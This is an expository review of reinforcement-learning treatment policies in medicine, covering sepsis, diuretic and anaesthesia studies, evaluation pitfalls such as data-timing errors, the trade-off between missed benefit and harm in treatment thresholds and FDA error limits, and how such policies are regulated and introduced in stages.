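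*Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* (2021) describes VentAI, an older system that also chose ventilator settings and had similar support. Its estimated return was 83.3 on the main dataset and 84.1 on a second one, against 51.1 for the physicians' usual care. This close agreement shows that the calculation is repeatable, but it does not rule out a bias common to both datasets.

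### How much depends on the way analysts split their data?

Analysts usually set aside part of their data to compare candidate policies before choosing a final one. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, measured how much the result depends on that split. Doctors give loop diuretics, which remove excess fluid through the kidneys, to patients who are short of breath because of fluid in the lungs. The policy decided each day whether to give one. The researchers trained it on 29,765 stays at a Michigan hospital between 2015 and 2018 and evaluated it on 6,805 stays from 2019.

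The algorithm sorted patients into 60 groups. As a precaution, it ruled out choices that doctors seldom made and penalised estimates based on little data. In 36 groups, the choice of treatment seemed to make little difference to survival, so the policy left the decision to clinicians. In 22 groups, it recommended what most clinicians already did. In the remaining two, it always recommended a diuretic, which clinicians gave only about a third of the time.

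Lee and colleagues estimated that the policy would lower deaths from 6.2% to 5.7%, though the interval for the reduction just included zero. Among the 2,152 stays that involved one of the two disputed groups, they estimated a fall from 3.8% to 2.2%. That is about 34 fewer deaths, compared with about 35 fewer across all 6,805 stays, so nearly all the estimated benefit comes from two groups out of 60. Patients in these groups were older and had mild kidney problems, which may be why clinicians hesitated. If clinicians gave the diuretic mainly to those who looked strong enough for it, the drug would seem more helpful than it is, as hospital A's second drug did.

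The effective sample size was 3,168 for all stays and 550 for the disputed ones, far larger than in the sepsis studies. The policy has only two options a day and mostly agrees with the clinicians. When Lee and colleagues removed the option of leaving decisions to clinicians, every policy's effective sample size was below 10% of the validation data, and they could not evaluate any of the policies reliably.

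They also repeated the work with fewer data splits and fewer ways of grouping patients. The table shows the worst policy that each procedure produced. The estimated death rate under clinicians' treatment decisions was 6.22%.

| Data splits | Groupings tried | Estimated death rate | Share of resampled test sets in which the policy beat clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | one | 7.46% | 20.2% |
| one | several | 6.24% | 44.9% |
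| ten | one | 6.00% | 70.7% |
| ten | several | 5.70% | 96.7% |

With one split and one grouping, an unlucky team using the same cautious algorithm on the same hospital's data could have ended up with a policy that seems to raise deaths by 1.2 percentage points. The comparison somewhat favors the full procedure, because that procedure appears to yield a single policy, while the shorter ones yield several and the table shows the worst. Even so, the spread among policies from the shorter procedures is a reason to be cautious about studies that report one policy from one split.

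### Do dose limits reduce the estimated benefit?

*Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared learning with and without fixed safety limits, using records of 614 periods of anaesthesia in burns patients aged 65 or over. The policies set the rates of propofol and ketamine, and aimed to keep blood pressure in a target range and inflammation low. Both were trained with conservative Q-learning, which discourages unfamiliar doses, so even the "unconstrained" policy was cautious. The constrained policy also had maximum doses and a limit on how fast a dose could change. It made no recommendation in 7.3% of cases because its confidence was too low.

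| | Imitation of clinicians | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value by importance sampling | 1.000 | 1.214 | 1.289 |
| Value by weighted importance sampling | 1.000 | 1.198 | 1.274 |
| Value by doubly robust estimation | 1.000 | 1.187 | 1.261 |
| Value by fitted Q-evaluation | 1.000 | 1.176 | 1.243 |
| Time with blood pressure in target range | 62.3% | 69.4% | 71.8% |
| Time with blood pressure too low | 18.4% | 13.8% | 14.2% |
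| Unsafe actions | 6.8% | 8.1% | 2.1% |

According to one sentence in the paper, the unconstrained policy had the higher value by importance sampling, at 1.214. But the paper's table gives 1.289 for the constrained policy, which ranks first by all four methods.

An algorithm without limits could have chosen the same doses as the constrained policy, so limits cannot raise the value of the best available policy. They can help only by preventing mistakes in learning. The constrained policy's lead may reflect that, or it may come from chance or errors in the evaluation. The blood pressure figures come from running the policies in a model learned from patient records, not from treating patients. If that model is less accurate at high doses, it cannot show what patients lose when a policy avoids those doses. The study found no sign that the limits reduced the benefit, but its evaluation was poorly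 suited to detecting such a loss.

### Measurements taken after the decision

In 2025 Shengpu Tang of Emory University and colleagues pointed out a timing error in how researchers prepare patient records for these algorithms. Researchers usually divide a hospital stay into fixed time steps and average the measurements within each. If they then pair that average with the treatment from the same step, the patient's "state" includes measurements taken after the treatment began, so the algorithm learns from information that a doctor doesn't have when choosing the treatment.

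Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 55 during the first hour of a four-hour step. The doctor starts a vasopressor, and the pressure is 79 for the other three hours. The average is 73, so the prepared data show a patient getting a vasopressor at a pressure of 73, although the doctor started it at 55. Patients whose average stays near 55 are often those in whom the drug failed, so the drug looks least useful at the low pressures where doctors most need it.

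Luo and colleagues fixed a related error when they prepared their sepsis data. The patient measurements had included the fluid given during the current four hours, which is part of the treatment the policy is supposed to choose.

Conservative training would probably not have caught the timing error. The error makes vasopressors look common at a pressure of 73, so the penalty for sparse data is small there. A method that keeps the policy close to recorded practice would keep it close to this false pattern, and off-policy evaluation on the same prepared data would repeat the mistake.

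*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) uses the corrected arrangement, in which the treatment in each step depends only on measurements from earlier steps. It also uses *batch-constrained Q-learning*, which rules out actions that doctors seldom chose for similar patients. A study needs both the correction and the constraint because they solve different problems.

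The correction creates a new problem when steps are long. A doctor often reacts to a measurement within minutes, so the measurement and the reaction fall in the same step. In the algorithm's data, the treatment then looks like a response to the previous step, and the measurement that prompted it looks like a result of the treatment. Frost and colleagues found that this happened to more than 70% of the glucose readings that had led to a change in insulin among intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. Longer steps made it more common.

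They then tested the consequences on 30 virtual patients, using a diabetes simulator like the one Thomas and colleagues used. A well-trained program acted as the clinician and made decisions at irregular times. Three algorithms learned from its records, either with the original timing or converted to steps of ten minutes, two hours or four hours. One algorithm imitated the clinician, and the other two, including conservative Q-learning, were designed to improve on its decisions.

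Conservative Q-learning clearly outperformed the simulated clinician with the original timing. With four-hour steps, it and the other two algorithms did worse than the clinician, and performance was as much as 60% lower than with the original timing. Fitted Q-evaluation on the data with two-hour and four-hour steps did not detect the failure and predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. A hospital could have started a trial based on such a prediction. The effect may be smaller in real hospitals, because the simulated decisions came at random times and the simulator tracks fewer measurements than an intensive-care unit.

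Four-hour steps are still the custom in sepsis research. Of the 13 studies Sun and Tang list, 11 used them, one alongside one-hour steps. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients, using records to estimate how well each policy would do. Policies with one-hour or two-hour steps did best overall and were the most stable when the algorithm used a fixed estimate of how doctors behave, but the pattern changed with a different learning set-up. Shorter steps also have a drawback. An 80-hour stay contains 80 decisions with one-hour steps, compared with 20 with four-hour steps, and the extra decisions make importance weights more extreme.

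### From silent tests to trials

Zhao sorts the evidence for a learned policy into six stages, each of which depends on the ones before it.

| Stage | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the model describe the real medical decision? | Clinicians' review of the states, actions and rewards |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Checks of coverage, confounding, missing data and timing |
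| Estimation | Does the policy seem to improve outcomes? | Several off-policy estimates, with uncertainty |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Subgroups, other hospitals, stronger confounding |
| Prospective study | Does the policy help in practice? | Silent tests, gradual introduction, randomised trials |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring and re-evaluation |

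Of the hospital systems described here, the vasopressin rule is the furthest along in testing. Its performance has been estimated at 227 other hospitals and it has undergone several stress tests, with mixed results. The diuretic policy has passed some stress tests but has data from only one hospital. VentAI and VentPilot have performance estimates from a second dataset or hospital. The AI Clinician also has estimates, but the timing error and the success of random policies raise doubts about the two stages that come before estimation. Estimates for the burns policy depend heavily on a learned model. None of these studies includes a prospective test.

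The safest kind of prospective test is a *silent* one. The policy runs on live data and the hospital stores its recommendations, but clinicians do not see them. The test shows whether the necessary measurements arrive in time, how often the policy would disagree with clinicians and whether its advice looks dangerous. It can also reveal the timing error. If a policy gives one recommendation at noon and a different one when the hospital later runs it for the same moment on the completed record, the later run used information that was not available at noon. A silent test cannot show that patients benefit, because they still receive the care their clinicians chose.

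A learned policy can change treatment only if clinicians see its advice, and the result then depends on which recommendations they follow. Suppose a policy would save five lives per hundred patients if doctors always followed it. If they follow it for 60% of patients, it will save three if their choices are unrelated to who benefits, and fewer if they reject the advice where it would help most. It could save more than five if they reject mainly bad advice. Trials should therefore record when clinicians override a recommendation, and Zhao also recommends recording how long they take to respond.

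Researchers have made more progress where a single decision carries little risk. In a *micro-randomised trial*, each person is randomised repeatedly, for example to get a message or not each afternoon. Zhao traces this design partly to HeartSteps, a series of studies on adapting prompts from mobile devices. Such trials yield many comparisons from few people. However, they often measure an immediate reaction, such as whether someone went for a walk, and improving that reaction may not improve health.

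Diabetes lies between these extremes, because patients make dosing decisions every day and glucose readings show the results within hours. At least one of the three prospective trials in the review by Frost and colleagues concerned insulin. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite 2024 work by Jafar and colleagues that reported simulated and clinical results for a system that advises people who inject insulin several times a day. They also cite the REINFORCE trial, in which an algorithm personalised messages about taking medication. Success with either would be weak evidence about vasopressors in intensive care, where a wrong dose can kill within hours and survival, the main outcome, is known only once.

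### Has anyone measured what caution costs?

None of the hospital studies described here measured, in patients, the benefit lost through caution. The burns study compared policies with and without dose limits, but in a learned model, not in patients. The diuretic study could not evaluate a policy that never left decisions to clinicians, so that policy's gains or losses are unknown. The studies of vasopressin and VentPilot compared a learned policy with clinicians, not a cautious policy with a bolder one. Researchers could measure the loss in the prostate cancer simulation because the simulator showed what happened under every policy.

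A trial could measure the loss from caution by comparing a cautious policy with a bolder one, but it would have to be very large. Suppose 38% of patients die under the cautious policy and 36% under the bolder one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about 9,100 patients in each group.

A more efficient design would randomise only patients for whom the two policies disagree. If they disagree for one patient in five, the whole difference comes from those patients, and among them it is ten percentage points. The trial would then need about 370 patients in each group, drawn from about 3,700 admissions. A silent test of both policies beforehand would show how often they disagree, and so how long the trial would take.

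## How do doctors and regulators weigh a missed benefit against a harm?

A trial can show how many patients a bolder policy would save and how many it would harm, but someone must still decide how much weight to give a missed benefit relative to a harm. Doctors make this judgment when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease, and regulators make it when they decide whether to approve a drug that may not work.

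### The treatment threshold

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer gave the standard rule for doctors in 1975. Suppose a patient has a disease with probability $p$. Treatment brings a benefit $B$ if she has it and does harm $H$ if she does not. On average, treating her gains $pB$ and loses $(1-p)H$, so the doctor should treat when

$$p>\frac{H}{B+H}$$

With a benefit of 10 and a harm of 2, the threshold is 2/12, or 17%.

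If a worst-case estimate halves the benefit to 5, the threshold rises to 2/7, or 29%, and patients whose chance of disease is between 17% and 29% lose the treatment. For a patient with a 25% chance, treatment is worth 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 2 = 1 by the best estimates and −0.25 by the worst-case estimate.

Only the ratio of harm to benefit matters, so halving the benefit has the same effect as counting every harm from treatment twice.

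*Net benefit* applies the same ratio to a whole group of patients. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced it in 2006 as part of *decision curve analysis*, a way to judge prediction models by the treatment decisions they lead to. For $n$ patients and a threshold $t$,

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{\text{sick patients treated}}{n}-\frac{\text{healthy patients treated}}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The last factor equals $H/B$. This invented example has 1,000 patients, of whom 180 are sick.

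| Rule | Sick patients treated | Healthy patients treated | Net benefit, best estimates (H/B = 0.2) | Net benefit, worst case (H/B = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 180 | 820 | 0.016 | −0.148 |
| Treat above 17% | 160 | 240 | 0.112 | 0.064 |
| Treat above 29% | 127 | 123 | 0.102 | 0.078 |

The higher cut-off leaves another 33 sick patients untreated and spares 117 healthy ones from treatment. If the best estimates are right, the net effect is as harmful as leaving about 10 more sick patients per thousand untreated. In the worst case, the higher cut-off does more good than harm, with a net benefit equivalent to treating about 14 more sick patients per thousand.

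A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, so doctors who weigh harms against missed benefits differently can each find the result for their own threshold. It seems better to draw the curve from the best estimates and show the worst case separately. Doctors can then see how much of a high threshold comes from the treatment's known harms and how much from caution about a new setting.

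### Do doctors count the two mistakes equally?

People often judge harm from acting more severely than equal harm from not acting, a tendency called *omission bias*. In a 1990 study, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a disease that kills 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that can also kill. Many would accept the vaccine only if it killed far fewer than 10 in 10,000. In 2005, Scott Aberegg and colleagues found signs of the same bias among lung and intensive-care specialists. In some of the study's written cases, more doctors chose the worse option when it meant leaving care unchanged.

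In the example above, a doctor who gives double weight to harms from treatment has a threshold of 29%. If an analyst has also halved the benefit without telling her, her threshold rises to 4/9, or 44%, although neither would have chosen one that high.

Benjamin Djulbegovic, Iztok Hozo and colleagues describe doctors' choices in terms of *acceptable regret*, the loss a decision maker can tolerate from a choice that turns out to be wrong. Suppose that leaving a sick patient untreated means a loss of 10 units, treating a healthy one means a loss of 2, and a doctor tolerates an expected loss of 1. If the chance of disease is $p$, withholding treatment has an expected loss of $10p$, so she is comfortable withholding it when $p$ is at most 10%. Treating has an expected loss of $2(1-p)$, so she is comfortable treating when $p$ is at least 50%. Between 10% and 50% she is comfortable with neither,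 and may order another test.

With a tolerance of 1.8 units, withholding treatment is acceptable up to 18%, and treating is acceptable from 10%. Two doctors with this tolerance could make opposite choices for a patient at 15% and both be content. A doctor who disagrees with a policy's advice therefore does not always think the advice is bad.

In 2014, Djulbegovic and colleagues tested threshold models by giving 41 doctors written cases of pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and acute leukaemia. Fewer doctors chose to treat as the benefit shrank relative to the harm, as the models predict. A version based on regret fitted their choices slightly better than the original, but chance could explain the difference. The sample was small, and doctors may answer differently when a real patient could die.

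### What do clinicians do with advice from an algorithm?

In a 2023 experiment by Venkatesh Sivaraman and colleagues, 24 intensive-care clinicians treated simulated sepsis patients with advice based on the AI Clinician. Some ignored the advice and some trusted it, but clinicians often followed one part and rejected or delayed another, which the researchers call negotiation. Explanations generally raised the clinicians' confidence in the system but did not determine which recommendations they followed.

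In the same year, Myura Nagendran and colleagues measured the effect on doses by asking 86 intensive-care doctors to each prescribe two drugs in 16 cases. Depending on the case, the doctors saw no advice, the doses other doctors had prescribed, an algorithm's suggestion, or that suggestion with a simple explanation. The algorithm's suggestion significantly influenced the doses, and adding the explanation did not increase its influence. Doctors' experience and attitudes to AI did not predict how they responded.

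An algorithm's influence on doctors can also do harm. In 2021 Maia Jacobs and colleagues gave 220 antidepressant prescribers written cases with and without an algorithm's recommendations. On average, the recommendations did not significantly improve the prescribers' agreement with a panel of experts. Wrong recommendations reduced that agreement when they came with a short, easily understood explanation.

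These experiments didn't measure patient outcomes, but they suggest that a policy's caution and its users' caution can compound. Suppose the best change in a dose is 0.20 units, a cautious policy recommends 0.10, and the doctor moves halfway towards the recommendation. The dose then changes by 0.05 units, a quarter of the best change. An analyst who expects doctors to follow the advice only partway has less reason to make the policy cautious.

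### What does a 2.5% error limit say about missed benefits?

Regulators usually judge a drug trial by a statistical test. A *Type I error* means approving a drug that doesn't work, and a *Type II error* means rejecting one that does. Trials almost always limit the chance of a Type I error to 2.5%, counting only errors in the drug's favour, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). Designers usually choose a trial size that gives 80% or 90% *power*, the chance of detecting the effect they hope for. The chance of missing a drug with that effect is therefore 10% or 20%, which is four or eight times the Type I limit.

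The limit implies a weight for missed benefits. Suppose a drug either works as well as hoped or does nothing, and both are equally likely before the trial. In a trial with 80% power, a result exactly at the limit is 4.8 times as likely if the drug works as if it does nothing, so the chance that it works is then 83%. By Pauker and Kassirer's formula, a threshold of 83% is right only if approving a useless drug is 4.8 times as bad as rejecting a useful one.

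In a larger trial with 90% power, the ratio is 3, and with 97.5% power it is 1. So the ratio depends on trial size, and the same 2.5% threshold can be strict for a small trial and lenient for a very large one.

*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) starts instead from the harm of each wrong decision. It measures a disease's severity by its deaths and years lived with disability relative to the number of people affected, on a scale from 0 to 1. This severity is the harm per patient of rejecting an effective drug. The harm per patient of approving an ineffective one is 0.07, which comes from applying the same measure to the side effects of medical treatment in general. For a trial of a given size, the paper's rule is again the treatment threshold, 0.07/(0.07 + severity).

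They also choose the size of the trial. Enrolling more patients makes both errors rarer, but it also harms more people if the drug is useless, and the longer trial delays a useful drug for everyone. The model includes a penalty for this delay that is proportional to the number enrolled. The treatment threshold in the table is calculated from their severities, and the other figures are theirs.

| Disease | Severity | Approve if the chance that the drug works exceeds | Best Type I error limit | Patients per group |
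|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 9% | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 13% | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 37% | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 58% | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 58% | 1.2% | 2,414 |

In the published version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) found that the best limit was above 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases they studied and below it for the other five. It ranged from 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and from 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

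The argument for setting different limits for different diseases is convincing, but the figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The model counts the whole burden of the disease as the loss from rejecting an effective drug, although it assumes a drug effect of only an eighth of a standard deviation. The formula would give a limit of about 4% for pancreatic cancer if the drug removed a tenth of the burden, or if one in ten drugs worked instead of half. The severity used for prostate cancer is an average over men with slow-growing tumours and men who are dying, so the 1.2% limit may suit neither group.

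Looser limits could also change which drugs companies test. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) suggests dividing the trial's cost by the company's earnings from an approved drug, then setting the limit at about a quarter of the result. If a trial costs $50 million and approval brings in $1 billion, the suggested limit is 1.25%. Above 5%, the company gains on average from testing useless drugs, and most approved drugs might then be useless. At 27.9%, a useless drug would have expected earnings of $279 million, far more than the trial costs. Montazerhodjat and Lo leave out this change in what companies test because they hold the share of effective drugs fixed.

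### Choosing the size of a trial by what patients could lose

Manski repeats three objections that he and Aleksey Tetenov raised in 2016 to choosing treatments by such tests. The theory behind the tests doesn't justify tolerating one error so much more than the other. The tests also don't account for how much patients lose from each error, and they compare only two treatments when a doctor may have several. Manski and Tetenov proposed using minimax regret instead, and chose the trial size that keeps the largest expected loss below a stated amount.

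Suppose a trial compares recovery rates under a new treatment and an existing one. If the hospital adopts whichever does better in the trial, about 145 patients per group are enough to keep the largest expected loss in the recovery rate to one percentage point. If it adopts the new treatment only when the treatment passes a significance test at the 2.5% level, the same guarantee requires about 5,300 patients per group. With 145 per group, the expected loss under the test can reach 6 points. This happens when the new treatment raises recovery by almost 10 points, because the hospital would still reject it 62% of the time.

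A trial with 145 patients per group would probably miss a rare but fatal side effect. The calculation also ignores distribution shift, as does most of the theory in Opocher's *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of the field. If the effect at the hospital could differ from the trial's by up to 3 points, even a trial with unlimited patients could leave a loss of 3 points. Once a trial reaches a certain size, the money for enrolling more patients would do more good at a second site.

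### The FDA's 2026 position on Bayesian trials

The FDA's draft guidance lets a company ask for approval based on the probability, given the data and earlier evidence, that a drug's effect exceeds a minimum. It describes three ways to set the required probability:

- Calibrate it so that the Type I error stays at the usual 2.5%.
- Interpret it directly, by asking whether, say, a 2% chance that the drug is ineffective is small enough.
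- Choose it to minimise expected loss, including the loss from not approving an effective drug.

The third option would allow a calculation like Montazerhodjat and Lo's. The guidance also lists the seriousness of the disease and the lack of other treatments as possible considerations, without specifying how much weight they should get.

The first option keeps most of the old trade-off. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) reports critics' view that calibration can set the required probability too high, which increases missed benefits. *Is control of type I error rate needed in Bayesian clinical trial designs?* (2023) proposes limiting the probability that a drug is ineffective given that its trial succeeded.

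The guidance deals with distribution shift by asking companies to justify the relevance of any earlier data they use and to simulate trials in which the new results conflict with those data, including cases where the drug has no effect in the new population. In one precedent, the FDA approved Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infection, in 2022 after an analysis of its late-stage trial that used data from an earlier trial. The guidance also permits *sceptical priors*, which treat large benefits as unlikely, for example after similar drugs have failed.

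The guidance is not binding, and Clinical Leader's *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026) still called it a draft in June. It covers drugs and biological products. Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials* notes that the FDA's device centre has not adopted it. That centre handles most software that recommends treatments.

### Rules for software that recommends a treatment

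American law exempts some of this software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions that the software must meet to be exempt. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a continuous glucose trace. It must work with medical information about the patient or from sources such as guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision, and it must let that professional review the reasons for its advice instead of relying mainly on the advice.

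An insulin policy that reads a continuous glucose monitor therefore counts as a device, though a policy that uses occasional blood pressure readings might not. The FDA used to object to software that offered only one recommendation. It now intends not to enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has not defined "clinically appropriate". According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that predicts a time-critical event remains a focus of oversight, so a policy for septic shock would probably still need review.

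The FDA does not check before release whether exempt software works at a new hospital or improves outcomes. Device developers must provide a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), they can also get approval in advance for later updates. Their plan must describe the changes, how they will develop and test them, and the changes' likely effects. Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that the developer then needs no new application for each covered change, though other changes may still require one. For example, a developer could plan to refit a policy to each hospital's records, and so relax its caution as evidence accumulates.

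The European Union's Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs treatment decisions is usually in class IIa or higher. It is in class III, the strictest class, if such a decision could cause death. Manufacturers must show that the benefits outweigh the risks and must keep collecting evidence after release.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI in devices that need outside assessment. Developers must use data that reflect the places and settings where the system is meant to work, and must monitor it in use. As in the United States, changes that developers specified in advance do not need a new assessment. The Act set August 2027 as the start date for these duties, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

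Both systems address distribution shift through data requirements, testing and monitoring, but neither requires developers to estimate how many patients would miss a useful treatment because a policy is too cautious. Developers may therefore find it easier to show acceptable risk for a policy that changes almost nothing than for one that helps many patients and harms a few.

### Should harms count for more?

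On one ethical view, a doctor's duty not to injure a patient is stronger than the duty to provide every possible benefit. A patient who dies from a drug she did not need has a complaint against the person who gave it to her that a patient who dies of her disease may not have. Patients may also stop trusting hospitals that accept deaths from treatment in order to save others.

New treatments often have unknown side effects, which is another argument for caution and a reason to raise the estimate of $H$. An analyst who also gives harms extra weight for this reason counts the unknown side effects twice.

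A second position gives equal weight to harms done and benefits forgone, because dying from a harmful treatment is as bad for the patient as dying for lack of a useful one. Rejecting a drug is also an action, since it prevents willing doctors and patients from using it. Opocher's interpretation of regret fits this view. If a policymaker had to compensate everyone who got the wrong treatment, the largest possible regret would be the most the policymaker might have to pay. People who missed a useful treatment would be compensated on the same terms as people harmed by a bad one.

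The distinction between acting and not acting seems most relevant to vaccines and preventive drugs for healthy people. It is less useful in septic shock, where doctors treat the patient under any policy, and giving a vasopressor later or at a smaller dose is also a decision.

A third position is that patients should set the weights themselves. At a 20% chance of disease, a patient who puts the harm at 2 and the benefit at 10 should accept treatment. A patient who sees the same benefit but dreads the side effects, and so puts the harm at 4, should decline. Montazerhodjat and Lo cite FDA public meetings that revealed a gap between patients' views of risk and the agency's. They add that a patient dying of pancreatic cancer may fear side effects less than a company worried about lawsuits does.

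A policy that gives only a recommended action hides these differences, because the developer has already chosen how to weigh benefit against harm. It could instead show the probabilities and the likely benefit and harm of each option. That is harder in an emergency, when the patient may be unconscious, and one patient's preferences can't determine whether a regulator approves a drug for everyone. A patient's preferences are also not evidence of whether a treatment works. If an estimate has been lowered out of caution and the patient isn't told, she may refuse a treatment she would have wanted.

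### Introducing a policy in stages

To limit harm while it learns about a treatment, a hospital can start with a few patients and expand if the results are good. The process is slower than necessary if the first stage stays small for long.

Suppose a hospital has 1,200 eligible patients a month, about 20% of whom die under current care. A new policy might raise or lower deaths by 5 per hundred patients. If the hospital randomly assigns a tenth of its patients to the policy for three months, the standard error of the difference in death rates is about 2.2 points. Assigning half of them gives nearly the same standard error, 2.3 points, in one month. The table assumes that the hospital then makes the right choice.

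| Introduction | Extra deaths if the policy is harmful | Deaths not prevented if the policy is helpful |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of patients for three months | 18 | 162 |
| Half of patients for one month | 30 | 30 |
| All patients for three months | 180 | 0 |

The slow version saves 12 lives if the policy is harmful and loses 132 if it is helpful. A hospital that considers both equally likely should prefer the slow version only if it considers one death caused by the policy worse than eleven deaths the policy could have prevented.

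A short, small first stage is still useful because it can reveal within days gross faults that a silent test missed. The hospital can then move to an even split. How much time this saves also depends on the outcome the hospital measures. If it counts deaths at 90 days, it must wait three months after the last patient joins, whatever the split.

Randomising individual patients is not always practical, because doctors who see the policy's advice for one patient may apply it to the next. The hospital can instead introduce the policy ward by ward, but patients on the same ward share staff and equipment, so it needs more patients to get the same precision as it would by randomising individuals. The hospital should also randomise the order in which wards adopt the policy. Otherwise a mild winter or a new head nurse could make the policy look better than it is.

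A hospital that adopts the policy can keep a random 5% of patients on the old care to detect later changes in how patients respond. At 1,200 patients a month, about three more patients would die each month than if everyone were treated under the policy, for as long as the policy prevents 5 deaths per hundred. Even after a year, the standard error of the comparison would be about 1.5 percentage points, so the hospital would detect a large reversal but could miss a gradual decline.
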